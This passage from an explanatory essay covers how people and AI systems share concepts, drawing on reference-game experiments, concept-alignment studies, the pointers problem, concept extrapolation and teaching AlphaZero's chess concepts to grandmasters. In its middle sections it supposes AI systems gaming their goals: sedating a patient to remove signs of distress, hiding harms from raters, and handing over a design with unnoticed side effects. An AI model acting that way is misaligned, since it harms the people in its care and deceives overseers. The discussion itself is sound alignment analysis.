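| Person and AI take turns | – | – | 54% | about 70% |

The mixed pairs did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, but after 50 rounds they still got three figures in ten wrong.

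Human pairs mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater", and cut their messages from 20 words to six. The AI pairs mainly described how the shapes were arranged, and shortened their messages only from 58 words to 56.

In a second experiment, some people played with a version of GPT-5 instructed to use comparisons, keep its messages very short and make them shorter as the game went on. Messages in these games were about as short as those between two people. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. More of the AI's partners thought it was human (59%, compared with 12% for the ordinary version). Two copies with the new instructions understood each other very well in short messages, though Jones and colleagues had adjusted the instructions based on how such pairs played.

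### Why pairs of AIs improved in one game and got worse in the other

The basket result probably depends partly on reasoning being switched off. In extra games that Zeng and colleagues ran between AIs with low, medium and high reasoning, the final scores were 91.7%, 91.7% and 100%, without the large drop seen in the main experiment. The researchers saw no evidence of common ground because the scores didn't rise steadily, but these pairs started with at most one basket wrong, worth 8.3 points, so they had almost no room to improve. There were at most two games per setting, so we can't conclude much.

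After the first round, the AI director also sometimes described baskets in the wrong order. A matcher could understand such a description perfectly and still put the basket in the wrong place. In the tangram game, the director had only one figure to describe at a time.

The instructions may have made the decline worse. They said that feedback from the previous round showed "DIFFERENT baskets", but the baskets were the same and only their order had changed. An AI that believed this had little reason to reuse a description. Simpler instructions didn't prevent the decline, but Zeng and colleagues don't mention removing the sentence about different baskets.

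The tangram players also saw the right answer after every guess, while the basket players saw theirs only after placing all 12 baskets. The tangram players swapped roles too, so each could copy a description that had worked for the other. Neither experiment varied all these conditions separately, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

In all the studies, the AI pairs didn't shorten their descriptions unless told to. Whether they "formed conventions" therefore depends on whether a convention has to save effort.

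### High overlap without a shared history

Partners who reuse each other's words may be forming a pact, so researchers measure the overlap between successive descriptions. Jones and colleagues divided the number of shared words by the total number of distinct words across the two descriptions. Zeng and colleagues used only the main content words and divided the number of shared words by the length of the later description.

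When the 11-word description of the dog becomes "happy dog", the two descriptions share only "dog" out of 12 different words. The overlap is 1/12, or about 0.08, by the first formula and 1/2 by the second. A pair that kept repeating all 11 words would score 1 on both. Forming a pact can therefore lower the score, so Jones and colleagues' finding that AI pairs ended with about twice the overlap of human pairs is weak evidence that the AI pairs formed better pacts.

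Shared training can also be mistaken for agreement. Two copies of a model may use the same words because they would describe the figure that way to anyone. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with false pairs, which combine one pair's description of a figure with another pair's description of the same figure at a similar stage of the game. If a pair's shared history matters, descriptions should overlap more in real pairs than in false ones.

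Human pairs passed this test easily. About one in five of their turns contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds of shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in false ones. For GPT-5 models with reasoning set to high, an average of 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs, and 98.2% in false ones. The models still chose the right figure in 95% of rounds by describing everything in detail, using about 59 words per turn to the humans' seven. They made more mistakes in later rounds.

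This is good evidence that an AI pair can succeed without a pact, but weaker evidence that AIs can't form one. With such long messages, almost any two descriptions of the same figure will share a phrase, so a shared history can't increase the score. The researchers also ended a game as soon as an AI revealed the label of the right figure. On average, the AI pairs referred to each figure only 1.72 times, compared with 3.93 for people, so they had fewer chances to settle on a name.

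The tangram pairs that went from 56% to 99% must have learned something during the game. The control by Wang and colleagues would help determine how much of what they learned was specific to the pair.

### Whether partners must see things in the same way

Jones and colleagues infer that partners need shared "interpretative biases", meaning similar habits of seeing and describing things, before they can build conventions. Their reasoning is roughly this:

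1. People succeed with people, and GPT-5 succeeds with GPT-5, so both are able to form conventions.
2. A person and GPT-5 do badly together, even when GPT-5 writes in a human style.
3. So success depends on how well the two partners fit together, and not just on what each can do alone.

This seems right but incomplete. The basket study offers some further support, since GPT-5.2 did worse with models from other companies than with a copy of itself. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored no higher than 62.5% in any round, though again there were at most two games for each combination.

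It is less clear that a shared way of interpreting things is what's missing. GPT-5 might just see tangrams poorly. If two copies both mistook an arm for a head, they could still understand each other, but a person would be confused. We could call this a difference in interpretation, but better vision would fix it without any change to the model's concepts.

The first rounds also give some reason to doubt the inference. Two copies of GPT-5 presumably share all their biases, yet they began at 56%, well below the 81% of human pairs. If shared biases explain the AI pairs' success, they must have helped more with learning from feedback than with first descriptions.

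*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can narrow the gap. The researchers had Google's Gemma-3-12B, which is much smaller than a commercial chatbot, write four descriptions of each image for another model in simulated games. They then trained it to prefer the shortest description that the other model had understood. For example, if descriptions of 12, seven and four words succeeded and one of two words failed, Gemma learned to prefer the four-word description to the other three.

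They tested the trained model with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and listeners' success rose by 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures). With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster. Rewarding success alone made the messages slightly longer over a game, and rewarding brevity alone reduced a simulated listener's accuracy almost to chance. Rewarding both works for much the same reason that the rational speech act model includes both information and effort.

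So a machine can learn to adapt its descriptions to people without copying examples of people doing so. But this doesn't refute Jones and colleagues, because the tangram model and the simulated listeners had already learned how people describe things by training on descriptions people wrote. Vaduguru and colleagues also tested only half of a conversation, since the person could click on an image but couldn't ask a question or suggest a better name.

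### Corrections that don't last

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) looked at questions and corrections more directly. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5, on a series of puzzles. A Helper, who could see the finished pattern, had to tell a Worker which four of 24 pieces to use and where to put them. The AI was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the rest. In half the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's progress.

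Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, because mistakes were then visible. Earlier human pairs without that view had compensated by talking more, but here the people and the AI asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections than the pairs who had it. Accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles in either condition.

Some corrections didn't last. One person asked the AI to add a cream piece with horizontal lines and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle the AI placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to ask again. Another person asked an AI Helper, "is that right?" It replied that it couldn't see the board, then went on to the next piece.

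People did adapt to the AI in one respect. It referred to pieces by code numbers, such as "ID 10", and several people started using these numbers themselves. This may have been a sort of pact, but one based on the AI's labels. Using the numbers reduced typing, but people had to remember which number went with which piece.

Poelitz and colleagues didn't test any human pairs, so their comparison relies on older studies that used different equipment. GPT-4.1's failures are also weak evidence about newer models. People may also fail to correct misunderstandings when they talk to an AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study in which people made less effort to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

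### What repair needs

Suppose the patient sends the chatbot a photograph of her arm and they start calling one patch "Italy" because of its shape. They don't need a common concept of a rash for this, and the name may work well for a week. Repair can therefore replace a shared concept when the partners only need to pick out a particular thing.

Even so, they need some shared knowledge to start from. The patient and the chatbot both have to know what Italy looks like on a map, just as "scary rodent" relied on shared ideas about rodents. In both experiments, human pairs got about four items in five right before they had any history together, and conversation improved this by little more than ten percentage points. The AI pairs playing with tangrams improved far more, but they were copies of one model. The mixed pairs are the most relevant to the patient, and they didn't come close to matching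 human pairs even with feedback after every guess.

Partners also have to notice the misunderstanding. If the chatbot comments on the wrong patch, the patient can see that and correct it. The tangram players had an even more reliable signal, because the game always showed them the right answer. In the theory of goal-oriented communication, a user needs this kind of feedback, which is called sensing. The conversation doesn't provide it when the chatbot misunderstands *serious*.

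A repair also has to last. If the patient corrects the chatbot's understanding of *serious* on Monday and the chatbot has forgotten by Thursday, she has to correct it again, but she may assume that she doesn't need to.

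## When a shared word is applied to an unfamiliar case

Even if a chatbot retains a patient's correction to its idea of *serious*, and so agrees with the patient about every rash they have discussed, the two may still disagree about a new one.

### "Keep the patient comfortable"

Suppose a nurse tells an AI system to keep a patient comfortable overnight. The system might have learned either of two concepts of comfort. Under the first, a patient is comfortable if she shows no signs of distress. Under the second, she is comfortable if nothing is bothering her that she would want fixed.

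| What happens | If comfort is showing no distress | If comfort is having nothing to put right |
|---|---|---|
| She shivers | Turn up the heating | Turn up the heating |
| She winces when she lies flat | Raise the bed | Raise the bed |
| She asks for a pillow | Send for one | Send for one |
| She cries because her daughter is late, and the system can now give sedatives | Sedate her | Ring her daughter |

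The first three cases can't show which concept the system has. The nurse wasn't careless, because the difference had no practical consequences until the hospital connected the system to the sedatives.

When a student nurse passes an exam, we don't usually worry that they will misapply its concepts in an unfamiliar case. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam written for people is a valid test of a machine only if the machine misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. No student nurse thinks a patient should be sedated because their daughter is late, so nursing exams don't check for that mistake.

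In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) looked for unusual misunderstandings by asking people and models questions such as "Is an olive a vehicle?", since a model might answer "Is a car a vehicle?" from memory. Some models counted "words" as a vehicle or as clothing, and classed things from other categories as weapons. They also called several vegetables fruit, though a tomato, for example, is botanically a fruit.

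There is a similar gap between people and language models for moral concepts. People extend a moral category to new cases partly by judging how typical each case is. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared these judgements with how close each action was to the centre of its category inside a model. The rank correlation was below 0.55 for every model and category.

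### Why instructions are riskier than descriptions

If the system misapplies *comfortable* when describing a patient, the description is false, and the nurse can look at the patient and disagree. An instruction that uses the word also covers situations the nurse hasn't seen, and the system may act on its mistake before she finds out about it.

A system that searches for the best way to carry out an instruction is likely to find the cases where the two concepts differ. Suppose the concepts match on 99% of possible plans. If the system described one plan at random, the difference would matter one time in a hundred. But if it compares 1,000 plans, the concepts will differ on about ten. Sedation is probably one of the ten, and it will rank first if the system is looking for the plan that best removes signs of distress.

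### The pointers problem

The nurse cares about how the patient feels, but she can only infer it from the patient's face, words and chart. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a quantity that a model includes but nobody observes directly. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's own models of the world.

In his simplified model, a person chooses the action with the highest expected value of u(X), where X is the variables in her picture of the world and u is how much she values each way they might turn out. She bases the expectation on her own beliefs, but she wants the variables themselves to turn out well. The nurse wants the patient to feel well, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that the patient did.

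Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some worlds, there is a genocide in a remote country, but few of the pictures show it. People rank a world lower only when they notice the mass graves, so the AI learns that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. Similarly, a system that learned about comfort from nurses' ratings of patients' charts might learn to keep distress off the charts.

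The person's variables may also have no counterpart in the system's picture of the world, or in the world itself. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A more ordinary case is a patient who says she won't be comfortable until someone balances her energy. If the system adopts her picture of the world, it will make bad predictions wherever she is wrong, but its own picture may contain nothing that matches what she wants.

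A solution would have to determine what, if anything, a person's variable corresponds to. Wentworth is fairly hopeful about *tree* because his natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that trees are a repeating pattern that helps any observer make predictions. *Comfortable* looks harder because it depends on what a particular patient minds.

One commenter replied that when there is no counterpart, the right response depends on how the person would want to handle its absence. People have plenty of practice at handling such cases. The patient who wanted her energy balanced might, on reflection, settle for a good night's sleep. This seems sensible, but the system would then need to know how she revises her beliefs as well as what she wants.

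### Two ways to understand what someone means

Another commenter asked why this should trouble a very capable AI, which would surely understand English. The discussion turned up two senses in which a system might understand what a person means:

- It can match her terms to terms of its own that refer to the same things.
- It can predict how she will use words and react to them.

Optimists think that if a system gets good enough at predicting people, its words will also come to refer to the same things ours do. A nurse who learns that a quiet patient was sedated may change her mind about how comfortable the patient was, and a system that can predict this must represent the difference between quiet and comfortable. Optimists can also point to current chatbots, which take a request for the butter to mean the butter on the table, not some other butter further away. If a system always acted exactly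 as it would if its words referred to the same things as ours, it is hard to say what it would lack.

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the pessimistic view. It distinguishes the method people use to decide whether something is a tree from what is actually a tree. People using that method would mistake a good papier-mâché tree for a real one. A system trained to predict people would benefit from learning their method, including its mistakes, but would gain little from learning what is actually a tree. Telling the system "I mean a real tree" doesn't help, because it may interpret "real" as whatever people would call real.

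One could also try to predict what people would say after studying botany. The post objects that such study might never lead to a settled answer, and that people's considered verdicts are less useful for predicting what they do than the method they actually use.

The system may also have to act when nobody is present to react. During training, a nurse's reactions show whether the system predicted her correctly. At night, when no nurse is there, the system has to rely on its own idea of how she would react. If it represents the world very differently from us, that idea might track something that merely accompanied her approval in training. We could have a nurse present all the time, but she might still be fooled.

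The system must also act on what it understands. Wentworth imagines an AI trained to get him to push a button. He promises to push it if the AI designs a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pushed the button. The commenter thought this was a separate problem of motivation. Wentworth replied that even if the system already knows what its designers mean, they still have to specify it well enough to train a system on it.

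Predicting people's reactions doesn't guarantee that an AI's words refer to the same things as theirs, as the swap of "left" and "right" showed. Prediction probably works well for "butter", because people notice mistakes at once. It is much less reliable for words about how somebody else feels, because a nurse could be wrong about a patient's feelings all night without anyone noticing.

### Working out what Alice wants

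A machine that ignores people's concepts can also draw the wrong conclusions from what they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied this using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers what they value. The observer calculates

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R),

where ζ is the person's behaviour and R, the reward function, is how much they value each outcome. The standard method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of how the world works, T. But people often plan with a simplified picture, which the researchers call a construal and write as T̃. They therefore have the observer infer both together:

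P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that is unlocked, though Alice may not know this. If she goes to the fast-food place, a standard observer concludes that she prefers it.

Suppose we watch Alice make three trips. On two of them the bakery is in the closed courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food place. On the third the bakery is on the open street, and she goes to it. We can use made-up numbers to show how the two methods differ. If Alice thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 90% of the time. If she thinks she can reach only the fast-food place, she always goes there.

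| Alice prefers | Does she know the building is unlocked? | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

The standard observer considers only the rows in which she knows and gives the bakery a probability of 0.009/0.09, or 10%. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely gives it 0.909/1.09, or about 83%.

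The researchers also give an upper limit on how much ignoring a construal can cost. If the observer uses what it has inferred to act in the real world, the difference in total reward between the two methods is at most

[γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

Here R_max is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last term is the largest disagreement between the true and simplified pictures about what an action will lead to. If that disagreement is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 times R_max. If γ is 0.99, it is 990 times R_max. These are upper limits, and the actual error may be far smaller.

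They then simulated cases like Alice's in three small mazes. The walls had pale squares, called notches, that a person could walk through, but some simulated people treated them as solid. In the hardest case, someone preferred a pink goal but could reach it without passing through a notch in only one maze. The standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

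A hundred participants watched the same routes and judged whether each person knew about the notches and preferred the pink goal. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred the preference, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% did. Their preference judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's.

These correlations are weak evidence because they seem to be based on only four points, one for each combination of preference and knowledge. Participants also read in the instructions that people always chose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it, and that some people might not be paying attention to the notches. So the experiment shows that people can use inattention as an explanation when they're told about it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The researchers had likewise programmed the possible construals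 into the joint method, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't be enough in the real world, where someone might overlook any of countless features.

### Whether concepts come before values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues conclude that people and machines must align concepts before values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into both. The child has no concept of volume, so the child and an adult might struggle to agree on a fair way to share juice.

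But the adult could use two identical glasses. The child would see equal heights, the adult would see equal volumes, and both would think the shares were fair. People with different concepts can agree about values in practice as long as they stick to cases where their concepts lead to the same judgment. The thesis is more convincing when the only glasses available are a tall one and a short one, because the child and the adult would then disagree about which shares are equal.

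A better objection is that we can't always separate concepts from values. To learn what *comfortable* means, a system has to learn what patients mind, which is part of what they value. The 2023 method also infers concepts and values together, rather than inferring concepts first.

That method also doesn't require the observer to share Alice's beliefs about the city. The observer knows that the building is unlocked, and separately represents that Alice may not know this. Alice probably has the concept of an unlocked building too, and is only missing the fact that this one is unlocked. The result is therefore better evidence that a machine needs an accurate model of the person than that it needs human concepts, though the machine could hardly represent Alice's mistake without some concept of a way through.

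### Whether alignment requires language

LaCroix claims that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. The argument in an earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022), starts from what economists call principal-agent problems. These arise when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for them. For example, someone who orders groceries online wants fresh food, but the grocer may want to get rid of whatever is about to expire.

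LaCroix thinks such problems come mainly from unequal information. If the customer could see everything the grocer did, she could make a contract that prevented him from cheating. Shared values aren't enough without information. If two people both win a prize when one guesses the number the other is thinking of, they want the same thing but will usually lose.

LaCroix argues that aligning a machine with people has the same structure, so it requires a way to pass information, and complicated cases require a very rich one. Language is uniquely rich because people can combine a limited number of words into unlimited messages, so complicated cases require language.

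The best objection is that information can pass between people and machines in other ways. Alice said nothing, but the observer still worked out what she wanted and what she didn't know. A system could learn much more from years of such behaviour. LaCroix could reply that Alice's trips settled two yes-or-no questions, and that nobody could convey "don't sedate her if her daughter is on the way" by walking round a city. I think that reply is fairly good for detailed instructions.

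Even if LaCroix is right, language is necessary for alignment but not sufficient, and the draft presents the claim as a lower limit on how hard alignment is. The nurse and the system can both speak excellent English and still disagree about sedation.

### Extending a concept deliberately

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes that AI systems should expect their concepts to break down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he calls it "model splintering" when the features underlying a system's goal no longer occur together in a new situation. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the goal sensibly to that situation.

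Armstrong gives the example of pictures in which smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have "sad". An AI gets a reward for happy pictures, whether it identifies them by the face or the word. Then it gains the ability to change the words. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that its reward could now be interpreted as being about the faces or about the words, and to generate both interpretations. The nurse's system faces the same ambiguity when the hospital connects it to the sedatives.

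Other cases have far more than two candidates. Suppose an AI learns to recognise pictures of one zero above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the AI could also recognise the pictures by any curve of either zero. Armstrong suggests that the AI can use new, unlabelled pictures to find out which features appear without the others. If it sees many pictures with a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the two digits.

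Once it has the candidates, the system can look for a plan that does reasonably well on all of them. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to add the logarithms of the scores. Suppose sedation scores 10 for removing signs of distress and 1 for dealing with what is bothering the patient, while ringing her daughter scores 5 on both. Adding the scores favours sedation by 11 to 10. Adding their natural logarithms favours the phone call by about 3.2 to 2.3, because a very low score on either candidate now lowers the total much more.

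Filan objected that the world changes constantly and that a concept could flip at any of those changes. Someone might want a high bank balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. There is no compromise between the two. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore a flip like this unless the person's behaviour or stated preferences point to it, just as scientists don't expect the laws of physics to suddenly reverse.

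That answer is reasonable, but as Armstrong admits, we rely on human judgement to see that the length of the blockchain is irrelevant. A system would have to share much of that judgement to extrapolate well. He also says he hasn't proved that the method works, and that we mainly need experiments to find out how easy it is to extend human values safely.

### When the system should ask

A shared core is enough for following an instruction when every concept that fits the earlier cases leads to the same action. If the patient is shivering, the system can turn up the heating without deciding what comfort is. When those concepts lead to different actions and a mistake would be serious, the system should ask.

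The nurse and the system can often use simpler concepts to settle a difficult one. "She is crying because her daughter is late. Should I give her a drug to make her sleep?" is a much better question than "Is sedation comfortable?", which uses the word in dispute. Models seem to share concrete concepts with people more reliably than abstract ones. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested vision-language models on the colours people associate with words. The best models often matched people on *banana* and *pig* but differed from them on *danger* and *hope*. *Comfortable* is probably closer to *danger* and *hope*.

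Armstrong thinks asking people is a stopgap for systems less capable than we are and won't work in the end. Wentworth's examples suggest one reason is that people can't judge consequences they don't notice or understand. A nurse can answer a question about one drug but might struggle to compare two treatment plans with hundreds of effects each.

Armstrong also thinks that it may be harder for a system to have the right candidate concept at all than to choose between candidates. If the system's only concept of comfort is showing no distress, it will find no disagreement between candidates about sedation and have no reason to ask. The hospital could guard against this by requiring the system to check with the nurse before using any equipment that it didn't have when she gave the instruction.

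## When the machine has concepts that people lack

A hospital's AI system can ask a nurse whether to use a sedative because she knows what a sedative is. But the system might plan with a concept that nobody at the hospital has. It would then have no obvious way to ask her about that part of the plan, and she would have no way to object to it.

### Why a machine's concept might be hard to explain

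The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treats a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities that a mind can tell apart. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and *blue* is one region of that space. He thinks most of the work in learning new concepts is acquiring new dimensions, and that dividing them up afterwards is comparatively easy.

Suppose a program learns to group rashes by how they look in ultraviolet images. It may group rashes that look nothing alike to a dermatologist and separate ones that look identical to her. She won't find the pattern by looking harder, because it depends on light she can't see.

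A new dimension can also make an old concept ambiguous. Before aeroplanes, landowners had little reason to ask how far up their property went, but courts and legislators eventually had to decide. A machine that acquired a new dimension would have to ask a similar question about our instructions, and we might not understand the question well enough to answer.

Concepts also depend on their purpose. A gardener's concept *weed* groups together plants that have little in common except that she doesn't want them. A visitor who knew nothing about gardening could study those plants without seeing why they belong together until she told him what she was trying to grow. Similarly, a machine's concept may look arbitrary to us until we know what the machine uses it for.

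### Two overlapping vocabularies

The Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim (2023) drew two overlapping circles in a talk called *Alignment and Interpretability*. The circle H stands for people's concepts and vocabulary, and M stands for a machine's. Kim compared the gap between them to the gap between two cultures. For example, the Korean word *jeong* means a non-romantic affection somewhere between liking and love that takes time to grow. Kim would have to tell her listeners a lot about Korean culture to explain it properly.

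Kim's example of something in M but outside H is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised everyone. Kim says players may be able to explain it at great length in hindsight but still don't know how to generalise it. She also expects a machine's most unexpected behaviour to come from this part of M.

A machine concept that we can't name could be any of these:

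- **Unnamed.** People have the concept but no word for it. They were scrolling through bad news long before anyone called it "doomscrolling".
- **Learnable.** People don't have the concept, but some of them could acquire it from examples.
- **Unreachable.** Nobody could acquire the concept, however good the teaching.

A failed lesson doesn't show that a concept is unlearnable, because the examples may have been poor or the learner may have needed another month. To show that a concept is unreachable, we would want good learners to fail despite plenty of time and several teaching methods, as well as a reason to expect failure. For example, nobody could hold in mind a concept that depended on hundreds of measurements with no simple pattern. Even then, people might be able to use the concept with an instrument, as the dermatologist could use the ultraviolet camera.

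### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

The best evidence on teaching machine concepts to people comes from chess. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human player by playing only against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its network, so the machine's concepts and people's partly overlap.

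Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts outside the overlap. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something concise that helps with a task and that one party can pass on to another. Their method goes roughly like this:

1. Find positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move, so that the answer probably depends on something it learned late in training.
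2. For each position, compare the sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers with sequences that it considered and rejected.
3. Look for a direction in the network's internal state that separates the preferred sequence from the rejected ones.
4. Discard directions that don't help a weaker version of AlphaZero to learn.
5. Discard directions that human games explain as well as AlphaZero's own games do.

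The internal state at one layer of the network is a long list of numbers. Let zₜ⁺ be this list after t moves of the preferred sequence and zₜ⁻ the list after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers look for another list, v, that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, and keeping it low makes most of them zero. (A list of nothing but zeros also meets the condition, so a working version has to rule that out.)

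Suppose the internal state had only three numbers. After one move it is (4, 2, 7) in the preferred sequence and (1, 2, 9) in the rejected one. After two moves it is (5, 3, 1) and (2, 6, 1). Only the first number is higher in the preferred sequence both times, so v = (1, 0, 0) works. The real layer had 16,384 numbers, so a great many directions could fit a few positions by accident. The researchers therefore relied heavily on the last two steps.

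To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained the early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that it wasn't just getting better at chess in general. The test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

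To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector v from patterns in the network's internal states during human games, then from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than two in every 100 of the original candidates passed both tests.

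The novelty test is the weaker of the two. It shows that a direction fits the AlphaZero network's representations of AlphaZero's games better than its representations of human games. But a grandmaster might understand an idea well and seldom get the chance to play it, so an idea could be rare in human games without being new to people.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are among the best chess players in the world. Each first tried to find the best move in about four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations. Finally, they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

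The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports the scores. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

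Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be luck. That standard error looks too low. The changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, and with eight rises, three ties and two falls, their standard error must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but much less decisive.

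One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a knight, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then went back to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance had weakened the defences around Black's king. This let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Players conventionally value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six, and they normally make such a trade only for an immediate gain. AlphaZero got a lasting advantage instead. The score of the grandmaster who studied this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

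It is less clear that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. They may have learned something more general, such as to expect a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible to this because they look for unobvious moves anyway. A better experiment would teach some players one concept and test them on another. The researchers made a similar comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught people.

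Failures are also hard to interpret. Kim mentions some concepts that none of the experts learned, and one grandmaster missed an idea in the final test after finding a similar move before the lesson. But coaches can spend months teaching one new thing to players at this level, and these lessons used about four examples per concept. The players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so these failures don't show that a concept is unreachable.

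Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's concepts differ from ours partly because it plays for different purposes. A human player gets tired, runs short of time and faces opponents who make mistakes, so it makes sense to choose a safe move or to complicate a drawn position. AlphaZero learned by playing against a copy of itself, and its training did not reward winning quickly. A grandmaster might therefore understand one of its slow plans and still be right not to play it.

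Even the researchers found the concepts difficult to describe. They roughly describe one as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned them without words and could then discuss them only by pointing to examples.

### Making up a word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts and for human concepts that machines lack. A good new word must be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. We have no word for the exact arrangement of chairs around a particular table, because hardly anyone would use it twice.

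They give three reasons for preferring a new word to a familiar one. A new word is shorter than a description, people can combine it with other words, as *house* gives us *houseboat* and *courthouse*, and it reminds us that the machine's concept may not be ours. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to assume the network has our concept of sentiment.

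To add a word to a language model, the researchers create one new embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) and put the word into a set of prompts, each paired with a better answer and a worse one. They then adjust only the new embedding until the better answers become more likely relative to the worse ones. The model works exactly as before for a user who never types the new word.

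In two of their experiments, the researchers taught Google's Gemma human concepts. One new word meant roughly "keep to the length I ask for". Without it, Gemma's answers were never as long as the test prompts requested. Adding it made many more of them the right length. Another new word meant roughly "vary your answers". When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have about a 69% chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Adding the new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

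In the third experiment, Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a word, *good*ₘ, on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely *good*ₘ", Gemma wrote one in rich, effusive language. When they asked for one that was "extremely not *good*ₘ", it refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest. Someone who experimented with the word could therefore learn something about Gemma's standards that isn't part of the meaning of the English word *good*.

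The effect on the scores was modest. Gemma gave the "extremely *good*ₘ" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not *good*ₘ" ones 3.2. This compares the word with its negation, so it doesn't show that *good*ₘ worked better than plain *good* would have. The experiment also tested only the model, not whether people could learn to predict what is *good*ₘ, which is what matters for sharing the concept.

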